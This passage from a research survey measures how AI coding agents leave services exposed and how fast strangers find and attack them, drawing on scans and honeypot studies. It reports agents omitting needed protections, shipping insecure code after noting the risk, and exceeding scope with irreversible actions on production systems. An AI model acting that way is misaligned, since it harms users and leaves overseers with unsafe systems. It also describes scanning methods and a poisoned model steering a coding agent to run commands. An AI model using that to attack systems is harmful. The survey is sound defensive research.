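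To determine who made the mistakes, the researchers traced the flaws through each project's history and kept only those that AI had introduced. In 55.5% of the 1,186 flaws, the agent had left out a protection that the application needed but nobody had explicitly requested. Only nine flaws came from a user's unsafe instruction. Another 72 arose because the agent left a necessary step to the user, who didn't take it. In one project, the agent had written code that exported the database to backup files, and the user published the files along with the code.

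Deng and colleagues did not run the same audit on applications written by people. Beginners building their first website without AI might do just as badly, though many would never get it online.

A tool that builds websites can repeat the same kind of mistake across many of them. A security advisory from 2025 describes databases behind Lovable sites whose rules about which records each visitor could read were inadequate, so strangers could read users' data without logging in. A well-known single case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose database was open to outsiders. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it together with OpenClaw as a case study in real-world security failures. Moltbook is weak evidence of how often such exposures occur, because it counts as only one application however many accounts its database held.

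### What controlled tests add

Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat the mistakes. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each request three times in each of eight set-ups, using three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for a total of 1,680 runs. The flaw came back in 25.8% of the runs.

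| Set-up | Share of runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Middle model, short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request includes detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Briefly mentioning production use cut the rate by more than half, but moving from the middle model to the strongest made no difference. Detailed instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used its own judgement less. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had mentioned the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

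The researchers chose tasks on which an agent had already failed once, so the 25.8% is higher than the rate for ordinary work would be. The experiment is better evidence about what changes the rate than about how high it is.

Other tests also select tasks in which security is difficult. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The best of six leading agents wrote working, secure code for 25% of the tasks. The failures include code that didn't work, and they cover 24 categories of weakness, many of which would not give a stranger access to a private system.

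Results can also depend on small details of the test. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested whether giving an agent written security requirements helps, using BaxBench, a benchmark in which AI models write the server side of web applications. At first the requirements seemed to do slight harm. In one web framework, 16 programs were correct and secure with the requirements and 17 without them. In another, the counts were 17 with and 19 without. The researchers then replaced some unrealistic test values, such as passwords that were too short, and re-ran the tests on the same code. This time the counts were 20 with the requirements and 17 without in the first framework, and 19 each in the second. Chance could explain either result.

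In one small test, recent models rarely made the crudest mistakes. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) checked 16 pieces of code by three Claude models from 2026 against SOC 2, a common security standard for companies that handle customer data. The first search covered four faults, including storage open to the public and hard-coded credentials, and found none. A second search, using a longer list of faults, found a web application with its debugging mode left on, which the paper calls the most severe defect in the collection. On a public server, this could let a stranger run any command.

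Sixteen samples are too few to show that the crude mistakes have become rare in general. Even if 17% of such code contained a hard-coded credential, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none in 16 samples.

### Cloud configurations

Agents that manage servers often write infrastructure as code, which consists of files describing the machines, storage and network rules a project needs. A program then creates these resources in the cloud. One line can decide whether a database accepts connections from the whole internet, and there may be no later step where anybody would notice a mistake.

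Published failure rates are high. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which over 90% of AI-written configurations could be deployed but fewer than 10% passed a security check. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini with prompts that explicitly asked for secure configurations. Still, 44% of ChatGPT's configurations and 34% of Gemini's contained a security smell, a pattern that often indicates a weakness, and came with no warning to the user.

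Neither figure separates open network rules, the fault that matters most here, from other faults, so they don't show that a third or more of agents' cloud set-ups are open to strangers. A configuration can fail a security check because it lacks encryption or logging, neither of which lets anybody in. The test scenarios in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* also came from insecure scripts on GitHub, and some steered the models towards an insecure answer.

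Another problem is the lack of a human comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that a high count of faults can mean that the model is careless, that it writes more infrastructure per file, or that the checking tool flags almost everything. Distinguishing these explanations requires running human-written files through the same tool. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) notes that people also make such mistakes often, and that earlier benchmarks for Terraform, the most widely used tool for defining infrastructure in code, tested whether files were valid but not whether they were secure.

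### Open agent software on the internet

Security companies have also counted the software that agents run on or connect to, by scanning the internet for systems that respond to strangers. Much of it consists of MCP servers, which offer an agent tools such as file access or database queries. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the scanning company Censys describes a probe that connects to each server and requests a list of its tools, but doesn't run any of them. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) gives the resulting total.

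Other counts cover AI models and agents. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan by Mysterium VPN for AI services in general. The security company Intruder looked for open chatbots and platforms for building agents. *Security Researcher Exposes 40,000+ OpenClaw Servers, 12,000 Vulnerable to API Key Theft*, from gentic.news, repeats one researcher's social media thread about OpenClaw, which is much weaker evidence than a documented scan.

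| Software | Number found | What the scan established |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 12,520 on 8,758 addresses in May 2026 (Backlist) | The server accepted a connection without credentials |
| AI services of several kinds | 36,769 by September 2026 (Paganini) | The service was reachable, and 2% asked for a login at the web-server level |
| Chatbots and agent-building platforms | Over 90 (Intruder) | Strangers could see the prompts and workflows |
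| OpenClaw servers | Over 40,000 (gentic.news) | The server was reachable, and 12,000 were reportedly vulnerable to key theft |

The counts can't be added because the categories overlap and "exposed" means something different in nearly every row. The OpenClaw count falls by more than two-thirds if it includes only servers from which a stranger could steal a key.

Firms also search for the same software in different ways. Bitsight, another security company, tried a few standard web paths on each machine and sent a valid opening request, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This kind of scan misses servers at unusual paths. The total also depends on the month a firm scans and on whether it counts servers or addresses, since one machine can host several servers.

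Some of these systems are public on purpose. MCP makes authentication optional, and a company that offers a search tool for its public documentation has no reason to require a login. Censys's total is therefore an upper limit on the accidental exposures among the servers it found. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to open servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine, to check whether a stranger could use the model.

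In most cases, a person probably made the mistake. Yang, Zheng and colleagues write in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often deploy such software. Some of them surely had a coding agent install it, but a scan can't show this. People also leak what their agents store. Within days of OpenClaw suddenly becoming popular in January 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users had made public. One secret gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documents.

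None of the scans can be used to work out what share of installations is exposed, because nobody knows how many copies of the software are running behind a firewall. Forty thousand exposed OpenClaw servers would mean that 80% were set up wrong if there were 50,000 in the world, but only 1% if there were four million.

### The rate that nobody has measured

No published study measures how often, per hour of ordinary work, agents open tunnels, create accounts or leave ports open without being asked. Commit scans can't supply this figure, because a tunnel that an agent starts from the command line leaves no trace in the code. The benchmarks examine finished programs and usually don't cover what is still running on the machine afterwards.

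*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't measure whether an agent stays within the intended scope when a person gives it a vague instruction about live servers. Agents from several companies have already exceeded the intended scope of their instructions by taking irreversible actions on production systems.

Measuring the rate would not be technically difficult. A researcher could record the open ports, running tunnels, user accounts and domain records on a machine before and after each session, and compare the changes with what the user requested. The sessions would have to come from everyday work, and the researcher would have to keep recording after each one to see which openings closed by themselves.

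The main obstacle is how many hours of agent work researchers must observe. If they observed 3,000 hours and found no exposures, the true rate could still be as high as one per thousand hours, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a company with 1,000 developers who each run an agent for five hours a day would have five new exposures every day. To lower that limit to one every two days, researchers would need to observe about 30,000 hours without finding an exposure.

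## Internet-wide scanning: what strangers can find, and how soon

An exposure left by an agent does no harm until an outsider finds it. Services on ordinary IPv4 addresses are the easiest to find, because one computer with a fast connection can try every address in under an hour. Many websites, and tunnels that run through a broker, respond only to visitors who know their name, which outsiders have to guess or find in public records or leaks.

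### How a scan of every address works

ZMap, a free program that academic researchers released in 2013, can scan the whole IPv4 internet from one computer with a single command. A search for open MySQL databases would go like this:

1. The scanner takes the port that MySQL normally uses, 3306, and sends one small packet to that port at every address. The packet, called a SYN, asks to open a connection.
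2. A machine that accepts connections on the port replies that it is ready. Other machines send a refusal or nothing at all.
3. A second program connects to each address that replied and works out what is running there. An attacker's version can also try to log in.

ZMap is fast partly because it keeps no list of the probes it has sent. It also needs no list of the addresses still to visit, although it visits them in a scrambled order, which spreads the load across networks. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) explain how this works in *Ten Years of ZMap*. The original version started from one number and repeatedly multiplied by a fixed number g, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime 2^32 + 15. For a suitable g, this produces every number from 1 to 2^32 + 14 exactly once before repeating. With the prime 7 and g = 3, for example, the sequence is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4,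 5 and then 1 again. Each number stands for an address, so the program only has to remember the current one.

About 3.7 billion of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses are usable on the public internet. On an ordinary one-gigabit connection, the scanning tool ZMap can send up to 1.488 million probes a second. At that rate, it can probe one port on every usable address in about 41 minutes. A ten-gigabit connection could in theory cut this to about four minutes. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Nmap, an older and more general scanning tool, would need 62.5 days for the same job.

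An internet-wide scan that probes each address once misses about 2.7% of web servers, mostly because of temporary network faults. Repeating the scan from another part of the world finds many of them. Missing a few matters little to an outsider who is looking for any open database rather than a particular one. A reply doesn't prove that a service exists, since some network equipment responds on behalf of machines that offer none.

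### Why uncommon ports and IPv6 are harder

Every machine has 65,536 ports, and a service can use any of them. At 41 minutes per port, one computer running ZMap would need more than five years to scan every port at every address. This limitation matters because services are scattered across ports, and only about 3% of unencrypted web services use port 80, the standard one.

Censys sends about 26.5 million probes a second, nearly 18 times as many as ZMap on a one-gigabit connection, but still takes nine months to scan every port. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report in *Censys* that the company therefore also scans about 200 important ports every day, checks 300 ports on known cloud networks at least daily, and uses statistical models to predict where else a service might be. They estimate that Censys sees 98% of services on the ten most common ports, but only 62% across all ports.

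A service on an obscure port can stay hidden for months, but moving it to a common alternative port hides it much less. Griffioen and colleagues found that the share of port 80 scans that also covered port 8080 rose from 18% in 2015 to 87% by 2020. An agent that starts a test server on port 8080 because port 80 is in use therefore does little to hide it.

IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, makes exhaustive scanning impractical. A single ordinary IPv6 network has 2^64 addresses (about 18 billion billion), and scanning them all on one port at Censys's full speed would take about 22,000 years. Scanners instead look up known names in the domain name system and probe the IPv6 addresses listed for them. A forgotten service that has no name and is reachable only over IPv6 is therefore fairly safe from strangers. But most services on IPv6 are also available over IPv4, so agents will rarely get this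 protection by accident.

### How often strangers probe an address

Researchers measure scanning with network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so nearly all the connection requests they receive come from scanners. Griffioen and colleagues used a telescope that averaged 71,536 addresses over ten years. It received 11 million scan packets a day in 2015 and 345 million in 2024. Probes per address rose from about 150 a day to about 4,800, or one every 18 seconds.

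Most of those probes target ports where a given machine has nothing running. For an exposure, the relevant figure is how often strangers try the open port. The study gives each leading port's share of the traffic, which can be used to calculate the average time between probes of that port at one address.

| Port | Usual service | Share of packets, 2024 | Average gap between probes at one address |
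|---|---|---|---|
| 3389 | Windows remote desktop | 2.2% | 14 minutes |
| 22 | SSH | 1.8% | 17 minutes |
| 80 | Web | 1.5% | 20 minutes |
| 443 | Encrypted web | 1.2% | 25 minutes |
| 8080 | Web, alternative port | 1.2% | 25 minutes |
| Average of all ports | Any | 0.0015% | 14 days |

Probes come in bursts, so a machine may receive one much sooner than average. For the least popular ports, the average gap between probes could be up to about seven weeks.

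In 2021, port 6379 received the most packets. It is the default for Redis, a database that many people run without a password. The same calculation gives one probe every 26 minutes. If an agent exposes such a database to the internet on a rented server with no firewall, a stranger will probably contact it within the hour.

The true rates are likely to be higher, especially for cloud servers. The telescope's network blocked the ports for Telnet, an old remote-login system, and Windows file sharing, both popular targets. Some scanners also avoid unused addresses. Richter and Berger (2019) warned in *Scanning the Scanners* that telescopes may severely underestimate scanning aimed at particular networks. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) compared a telescope with honeypots (decoy systems that record who attacks them) at five cloud providers and found that many attackers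 who target the cloud never contact the telescope. The Censys paper cites an average of 20 probes a minute for one company's honeypots, about six times the telescope's rate.

A small number of organisations send much of this traffic. Griffioen and colleagues found that companies and research groups that scan openly make up 0.16% of sources but send 33% of packets. Home connections make up 55% of sources and send 23% of packets. Many of these are probably infected devices, such as cameras and routers, that belong to botnets (groups of compromised machines under common control). Security companies and botnets also use some of the same tools. Durumeric and colleagues attribute 35% of TCP scanning packets in early 2024 to the scanner ZMap, mostly from security companies and cloud providers, but the operators of two botnets also built it into their malware between 2021 and 2023.

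More traffic doesn't necessarily mean that more people are looking. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield Honeypot Log Volume Increase* describes a web honeypot that produced nearly 58 gigabytes of logs in a single day, up from the previous record of about 35. The busiest source was a group of six addresses that made about 20 billion requests for just 55 different pages, and requesting the same page repeatedly doesn't help a scanner discover more.

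When someone publishes a new software flaw, scanning for the port the software uses jumps, then returns to normal within weeks. An agent that leaves an outdated version exposed during those weeks is more likely to attract an attacker with a working exploit than one that does so a few months later.

### Search engines for exposed machines

An outsider can find exposed services without running a scan. Shodan, which started in 2009, and Censys, which started in 2015, scan the internet continuously and let users search the results, for example for open databases of a certain version.

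To measure how soon Censys and Shodan find a new service, Durumeric and colleagues started 100 honeypots on Google's cloud over nine days in September 2024 and recorded when each company's scanners first connected to each port. Censys took 12.3 hours on average and Shodan 76.5, but the times varied greatly by port.

| Service | Censys, average hours | Shodan, average hours |
|---|---|---|
| Web page on port 80 | 2.4 | 68.2 |
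| Web page on port 443 | 2.4 | 77.1 |
| Windows remote desktop | 7.5 | 97.8 |
| MySQL database | 8.0 | 87.6 |
| SSH on port 2222 | 8.0 | 59.5 |
| Web page on port 500 | 75.5 | Not found |

The researchers work for Censys, and the comparison favors their product, but the test is simple and outsiders could repeat it. It measures when the first connection happens, so customers may not see a listing until slightly later.

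If the public load balancers that OpenAI's agents created in July 2026 stayed up for about a day and used an ordinary web port, Censys very probably connected to them, while Shodan probably did not. Both would usually miss a test server that an agent runs for 20 minutes. When a check of a listed service fails, Censys marks the entry and removes it after 72 hours. Some competitors keep results far longer, and only about 10% of what the Chinese search engine ZoomEye returned was still online when the researchers checked.

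Being listed on the search engines Censys or Shodan seems to attract attackers. Izhikevich and colleagues set up 33 honeypots on Stanford University's network, each offering a web page, SSH and Telnet. They blocked both search engines from eight of them. On another 18, they let either Censys or Shodan find only one of the three services. The last seven had addresses where both search engines had previously listed a web page, though neither could see the new services. The researchers then compared the malicious traffic per hour on these two groups with that on the eight unlisted machines.

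| Service | Listed on Censys | Listed on Shodan | Address listed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.0 times | 5.8 times | 7.3 times |
| SSH | 2.5 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Telnet | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

Attackers also tried about three times as many different SSH passwords on listed machines. The exact multiples are unreliable, because each combination of service and search engine had only three honeypots, and not every difference was statistically significant. Even among four matching honeypots in Singapore in the same study, one received traffic from about a thousand times as many addresses on one foreign network as the others did. But the differences between listed and unlisted machines all go in the same direction, which makes it fairly likely that some attackers choose targets from these lists.

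The result for previously listed addresses matters for agents that rent servers, because cloud providers reuse addresses and a new machine can receive one that attackers have already listed. Its owner may see attacks within minutes that are unrelated to what the agent has just opened.

Search companies are trying to keep attackers out. Censys gives different users different levels of access and reviews applications from researchers, but it has still seen malicious users in its research programme. Determined attackers can also always scan the internet themselves with ZMap.

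### Finding a service by its name

Scanning by address misses much of the web. A single machine can host thousands of websites at one address, and the name in the visitor's request determines which one it shows. Most web services respond properly only when the request includes the right name.

The quickest known way for a machine's name to become public is through certificate transparency, the system of public logs that METR suspects led an attacker to its researcher's dashboard. Google's Chrome browser has required newly issued certificates to appear in these logs since 2018. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues studied how the logs leak machine names and showed that bots were already watching the logs.

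*Uninvited Guests*, by Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, measured how fast those bots respond. Over ten weeks from November 2021, the researchers obtained 4,657 certificates for new names on 12 servers. Each name contained its creation time and five random characters so that nobody could guess it, and the researchers advertised the names nowhere else. Some names also included a company that phishers often imitate, others a technical word such as "sql" or "wp-admin", and the rest a fruit, vegetable or colour.

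The first request came 5.9 minutes after the certificate on average, and 12 seconds after it in the fastest case. The domain names received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 IP addresses. Less than 2% of the bots' IP addresses were used to contact servers both by domain name and by IP address alone. People who scan IP addresses and people who watch certificate logs therefore seem to be largely separate groups, and a new website with its own certificate attracts both.

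Many of these visitors were probably harmless. About three-quarters requested only the home page, and most visited only the names that imitated well-known companies, as a firm hunting for phishing sites would. The researchers found only 4.5% of the addresses on the lists of suspicious machines they checked. But they identified 105 malicious campaigns, groups of related requests that included attempts to steal data or exploit flaws. Some bots requested login pages or a file that reveals whether a site's code history is open to download.

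If the name of METR's dashboard was in a certificate log, its first visitors probably arrived within minutes, though the thief may not have been among them. An agent that puts a web application online at its own hostname should test the login before requesting the certificate, because the next morning is too late to keep strangers out.

Passive DNS is slower but covers more names. When someone opens a website, a server called a resolver looks up the name for them. Some resolver operators share records of these lookups, without the user's identity, and companies sell access to the combined database. A name with no certificate of its own and no public link can end up in the database because one person visited it. Some websites that check suspicious links for malware can also reveal names, because they publish the links people submit. Outsiders also search all this data for dangling DNS records.

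Attackers can find a site or file by guessing if its name is predictable. Bots try names such as "test" and "staging" under a company's domain, and they try likely file names on sites they have already found. *Differentiating Between a Targeted Intrusion and an Automated Opportunistic Scanning* (Gruen, 2026) describes a single machine that sent about 960 requests to a honeypot in ten seconds on January 31, 2026. It worked through a list of hundreds of possible names for backups, database copies and compressed archives, trying each once. Backing up a database before changing it is good practice, but an agent that saves the copy in a website's public folder creates the kind of file the bot was looking for. With Python's simple web server, a visitor usually doesn't have to guess, because the server lists the files in any folder that has no home page.

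### Tunnels behind a broker

A tunnel through a broker is much harder to find by scanning. A scanner that probes the laptop's address finds nothing, and one that probes the broker's server can't reach the tunnel without knowing its name.

Certificate logs often don't reveal individual tunnels either. A broker can use one wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under its domain, so the log shows the domain but not the tunnels. A developer who gives a tunnel a custom name under their own domain may lose this protection, because that name may need a new certificate.

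Random tunnel names still leak through passive DNS. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Port Forwarding Services Are Forwarding Security Risks*, searched two passive DNS databases for websites behind ngrok and Oray, a broker used mainly in China. Between June and December 2022 they found 6.87 million tunnel names, 2.83 million of them from ngrok. When the colleague in the first section's example opened the sales dashboard, that one visit could have put the tunnel's name in such a database. Censys also buys passive DNS data to find websites, so a tunnel could in principle turn up there without anyone posting its address.

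However, the tunnel has usually gone by the time a stranger tries its name. Each day, the researchers tested only names that had been looked up in the previous week. Of the 6.87 million names, 275,513 (4%) ever responded. For ngrok, the share was 1.6%. Nearly half of the sites that responded showed only error pages, some with a message that the tunnel's program was offline.

| | ngrok | Oray |
|---|---|---|
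| Names found | 2,832,033 | 4,033,136 |
| Sites that responded | 46,110 | 229,403 |
| Of these, lasted less than 2 days | 83% | 51% |
| Of these, lasted less than 10 days | 93% | 84% |

The daily checks missed many tunnels that lasted only hours, and passive DNS is more likely to record names that people visit often or for a long time, so tunnels probably close even sooner than the table suggests. A coding agent's tunnel that closes at the end of a session would seldom last long enough for a stranger to find it this way. The 7% of ngrok sites that lasted ten days or more are a better comparison for the tunnels on the Mac that Elastic examined, where start-up entries kept them running.

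Another weakness of free ngrok tunnels in 2022 was that their names included the public address of the network behind the tunnel, after a short random code. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the code has four hexadecimal characters, which allows only 65,536 combinations. An attacker targeting one office could have tried them all, though ngrok might have noticed. Searching the whole internet for open tunnels this way would not have been practical.

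Of the responding sites that served a real page, 32% belonged to categories that Wang and colleagues considered sensitive, including office systems, code repositories and controls for industrial equipment. Of these sensitive sites, 18.57% had no login, and most of the rest asked only for a username and password. Roughly 6% of the sites with a real page were therefore both sensitive and open to anyone. Few users added protection at the broker, and only 7% of the responding ngrok sites used ngrok's password option.

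These proportions may not hold for tunnels that agents open. People set up the tunnels in the sample, mostly before coding agents existed, and 83% of the sites that responded used Oray. Many of Oray's customers use it for permanent jobs such as video surveillance, whereas an agent is more likely to publish a half-finished application or a test page. The study also can't show what share of all tunnels a stranger could find, because it missed any tunnel that appeared in neither database.

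If nobody posts the address, then, most short-lived tunnels probably close without a visit from an outsider.

### How much of the attention is hostile

GreyNoise, a company that tracks scanners, placed 24 new sensors on five networks and found that benign scanners often discover vulnerable systems before malicious ones do. Their operators sometimes report what they find, so quick discovery can shorten an exposure.

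Izhikevich and colleagues measured how much of the traffic to their honeypots was hostile, meaning that the visitor tried to log in, bypass a login or change something on the machine. About 76% of SSH traffic and 66% of Telnet traffic met this definition, but only 25% of the messages to port 80, the standard web port, carried an attack. Counting every contact as an attack would therefore exaggerate the danger somewhat for a login service and much more for a web page.

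In the search-engine experiment, total traffic to a Telnet service rose about 73-fold when Censys listed it, but malicious traffic rose only 1.6-fold.

A count of hostile messages can also be too low, because just reading an open dashboard would be harmless under Izhikevich and colleagues' definition.

An attacker can also scan from one machine and attack later from another. Griffioen and colleagues found that few scanners return from the same address, apart from the companies and research groups that scan openly. The owner of an exposed database might see one harmless probe on Monday and a theft from an unfamiliar address on Thursday, with nothing in the logs to connect them.

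## Decoy servers: how soon an open service is attacked

Most strangers who find an open service do nothing more with it. Researchers study the others by putting decoy servers, called honeypots, online and recording what visitors try. In a 2021 experiment with 320 honeypots, attackers logged in to four-fifths of them within a day, but these had easily guessed passwords such as "admin". Many of the larger attack counts from other honeypots consist mainly of contacts that did no harm.

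### What a decoy can record

*Decoy Databases* (Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2025) classifies honeypots by how much they let a visitor do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only the surface of a service, such as a login screen that accepts no password. It records who connected and which passwords they tried, but not what they would have done inside. A medium-interaction honeypot lets visitors in and answers their commands with prepared responses. A high-interaction honeypot is a real system, such as a working database of invented customers. The researchers' hosting provider refused to allow high-interaction honeypots on the same network as the simpler decoys because an intruder might misuse a real system.

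An "attack" can be a password guess on one honeypot and a destroyed database on another. Song and colleagues avoid the word and divide visitors into scanners, who connect and leave, scouts, who try to log in or look around, and exploiters, who try to change the database or take over the machine it runs on. Retrieving data counts as scouting, so a visitor who copied a customer list and changed nothing would apparently not be an exploiter, although the theft may be the worst outcome for the owner.

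### Guessable passwords in 2021

*Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds* describes decoys that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in July and August 2021. There were 80 decoys for each of four services: SSH, the database Postgres, Windows remote desktop and Samba, a file-sharing program. The team made them easy to enter, with username and password pairs such as "admin" and "admin" or "guest" and "guest". It counted a compromise each time somebody logged in, and then rebuilt the decoy from scratch.

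Attackers got into 80% of the decoys within 24 hours and into all of them within a week. SSH fell fastest.

| Service | Mean time to first compromise | Estimated chance within 1 hour | Estimated chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 3.1 hours | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| Postgres | 8.5 hours | 11% | 94% |
| Windows remote desktop | 11.1 hours | 9% | 88% |
| Samba | 41.4 hours | 2% | 44% |

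The mean times come from Unit 42, and the percentages are rough estimates calculated from them. The calculation assumes that successful intruders arrive at random and at a steady rate, so the chance of a compromise within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time to compromise in hours. Averaged over the four services, this gives 82% within a day. Unit 42 observed 80%, so the assumption seems reasonable.

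Unit 42 concludes that attackers need only a few minutes, but its own averages are longer. By the same calculation, if an agent runs a test server with a guessable SSH password for 20 minutes, there is about a 10% chance that an attacker gets in. Unit 42 also reports that one attacker compromised 96% of the Postgres decoys within 30 seconds. This describes how quickly the attacker moved between targets, not how soon the decoys were compromised after going online, which took 8.5 hours on average.

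After the first intruder, others followed more quickly. Attackers logged in to the average SSH decoy 26 times a day, or once every 55 minutes, and to the busiest one 169 times in a single day. Bursts of activity and a few very popular decoys could explain much of the difference between this interval and the three-hour wait for the first intruder. Attackers may also return to addresses that have worked before.

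On 48 of the decoys, Unit 42 blocked between 600 and 3,000 addresses of known scanners and updated the list daily. This made no significant difference to the number of attackers. One reason is that 85% of attackers' addresses appeared on only one day, so the previous day's list was of little use. The list was also tiny compared with the more than 700,000 scanner addresses a day in the team's scanning data. Staying off Censys and Shodan may still help, since Izhikevich and colleagues found less malicious traffic on machines that neither engine had listed.

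These times apply fairly directly to a test database that an agent leaves reachable with the password "admin". Guessing would take far longer to open a service with a long random password, and in practice would almost never succeed. An intruder may get into a service with no login sooner, because there is nothing to guess.

### What intruders do to a database

Song and colleagues ran 278 decoy databases for 20 days in March and April 2024. Only 3,340 addresses contacted the 220 low-interaction decoys, about 50 an hour for the whole set, whereas an earlier study of Telnet had recorded more than 200,000 addresses. Of the 3,340 addresses, 1,468 belonged to known research groups and security companies, which mostly looked and did nothing more.

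The password guessers used only 599 addresses but made about 18.2 million login attempts, 99.5% of them against Microsoft's SQL Server. Four addresses at one hosting company made around four million attempts each and kept going for 16 to 19 of the 20 days. On SQL Server alone, the guessers tried more than 240,000 combinations of username and password, so changing the default password to another common one would give little protection.

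Results also depend on how the decoy behaves. The low-interaction PostgreSQL decoys received very few login attempts, but ten medium-interaction decoys that refused every login received 29,217. Another ten that accepted every login received 14,084, because bots logged in once and carried on with their script. A database that accepts anybody can therefore receive fewer login attempts than a locked one, even though it is in much more danger.

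On the 58 decoys that allowed visitors to go further, visitors from 324 of 3,665 addresses (9%) tried to exploit the database. Some changed its contents or settings. Others copied the data, deleted it and demanded a ransom, and others used the database to take over the machine it ran on. The ransom notes came from 62 addresses but used only two templates, so a few groups were probably behind them.

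An agent that leaves a database of worthless test data open can therefore still let an intruder take over the whole server. Intruders also look at the data they find. When the researchers filled some Redis decoys with fake logins, intruders listed the entries and then examined them one by one, which nobody did on the empty decoys.

### A connection is not an exploit

Operators of decoy servers often count every contact as an attack. *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a decoy at the University of Dhaka that offered SSH and Telnet. It received 63,247 hits from 4,262 addresses, the first in less than an hour. But only 14 of the addresses, or about one in 300, tried to download malware. The other hits include probes, failed logins and perhaps successful logins by visitors who then left. The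 total is good evidence that outsiders find an open service quickly, but not that they harm it quickly.

*A connection is not an exploit*, by the security company OffSeq, makes this criticism with far more data. OffSeq's five decoys ran for 27 days, ending on July 20, 2026, and logged 5,446,849 events labelled with a CVE, the catalogue number of a known software flaw. OffSeq then checked what had actually happened in each case.

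| What the visitor did | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connected or guessed passwords | 5,343,917 | 98.11% |
| Checked for a particular flaw without attacking it | 99,360 | 1.82% |
| Sent a working exploit | 3,572 | 0.066% |

The decoys assigned misleading labels. The remote-desktop decoy imitated a machine with a famous flaw called BlueKeep and gave every connection the BlueKeep label. The nearly 3.6 million BlueKeep attacks it recorded were really connections and password guesses.

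OffSeq sells honeypot data and advertises that it filters out such noise, so it gains if readers distrust its competitors' larger numbers. The argument still holds, because OffSeq applies it to its own total and the distinction doesn't depend on special data. The owner of a forgotten server can learn almost nothing about the chance of a break-in from a report of millions of attacks.

The 3,572 exploits were a tiny share of the total, but they still arrived on average every 11 minutes across the five decoys, or every 54 minutes at each one. Most would have failed against a typical agent-created exposure because they only work on particular products. The most common one targets a 2021 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, so it would not work on a developer's dashboard.

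OffSeq's method also understates the danger to services that need no exploit. A password guess that would fail against a strong password gives an attacker full access if the password is "admin". On OffSeq's own SSH decoy, visitors from at least 17 addresses logged in, deleted the existing SSH keys and installed one belonging to a cryptocurrency-mining botnet called Outlaw. OffSeq attributes these sessions to a human typing by hand, but the same commands came from three countries within three minutes, which looks much more like a script. If a database has no login, an attacker can steal the data with an ordinary request.

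### Decoys that imitate what agents leave

Agents are more likely to leave behind a model server than a 2021 mail server. A model server is a program that lets other software send requests to an AI model, and Ollama is one of the most popular. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, explains that Ollama has no login by default, so anyone who can reach it can use the model for free. Researchers have found about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet.

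In late October 2026 the fraud-prevention company Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated Ollama and two similar programs. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that the first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, 11,312 addresses sent 426,832 requests. About three-quarters of the requests only checked which models were available or whether the server was running, and 630 addresses, about 6%, asked a model to write something. OffSeq's criticism applies here too, but 630 is still a lot for 14 servers in four weeks.

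Many visitors first checked that the model was real. Some asked how many sheep a farmer has left after the others run away, changing the numbers each time so that a stored answer would be wrong. Others tried to do more than run up the owner's bill. In about 40 requests, visitors tried to make Ollama build a "model" from a private system file. Three visitors tried to use the server to scan its internal network, and some tried to replace the model with their own. A replaced model is dangerous if a coding agent depends on it, because whoever controls the model's answers can tell the agent to run commands on the developer's machine.

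Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, pose as a powerful model server with 500 stored answers. It also advertised an MCP server with a tool called "get_credentials". Shodan found the decoy within three hours. An hour later, visitors began asking what it could do. In the last week of the month-long test, visitors made 175 attempts to use the model, about one an hour. They also requested the standard file that lists a machine's MCP servers and searched many folders for .env files, which often hold passwords and keys. The researcher saw no attempts to take over the machine itself. Kaspersky finds this surprising and suspects gaps in the logging.

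Attackers also learned the details of agent software quickly. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a decoy from January 2026 that imitated the gateway of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, which receives commands for the agent. The first probes came within minutes, and within hours visitors were sending requests written for the gateway's protocol. According to SecurityBrief Asia, they mostly ignored the chatbot and used the gateway directly as a programming interface.

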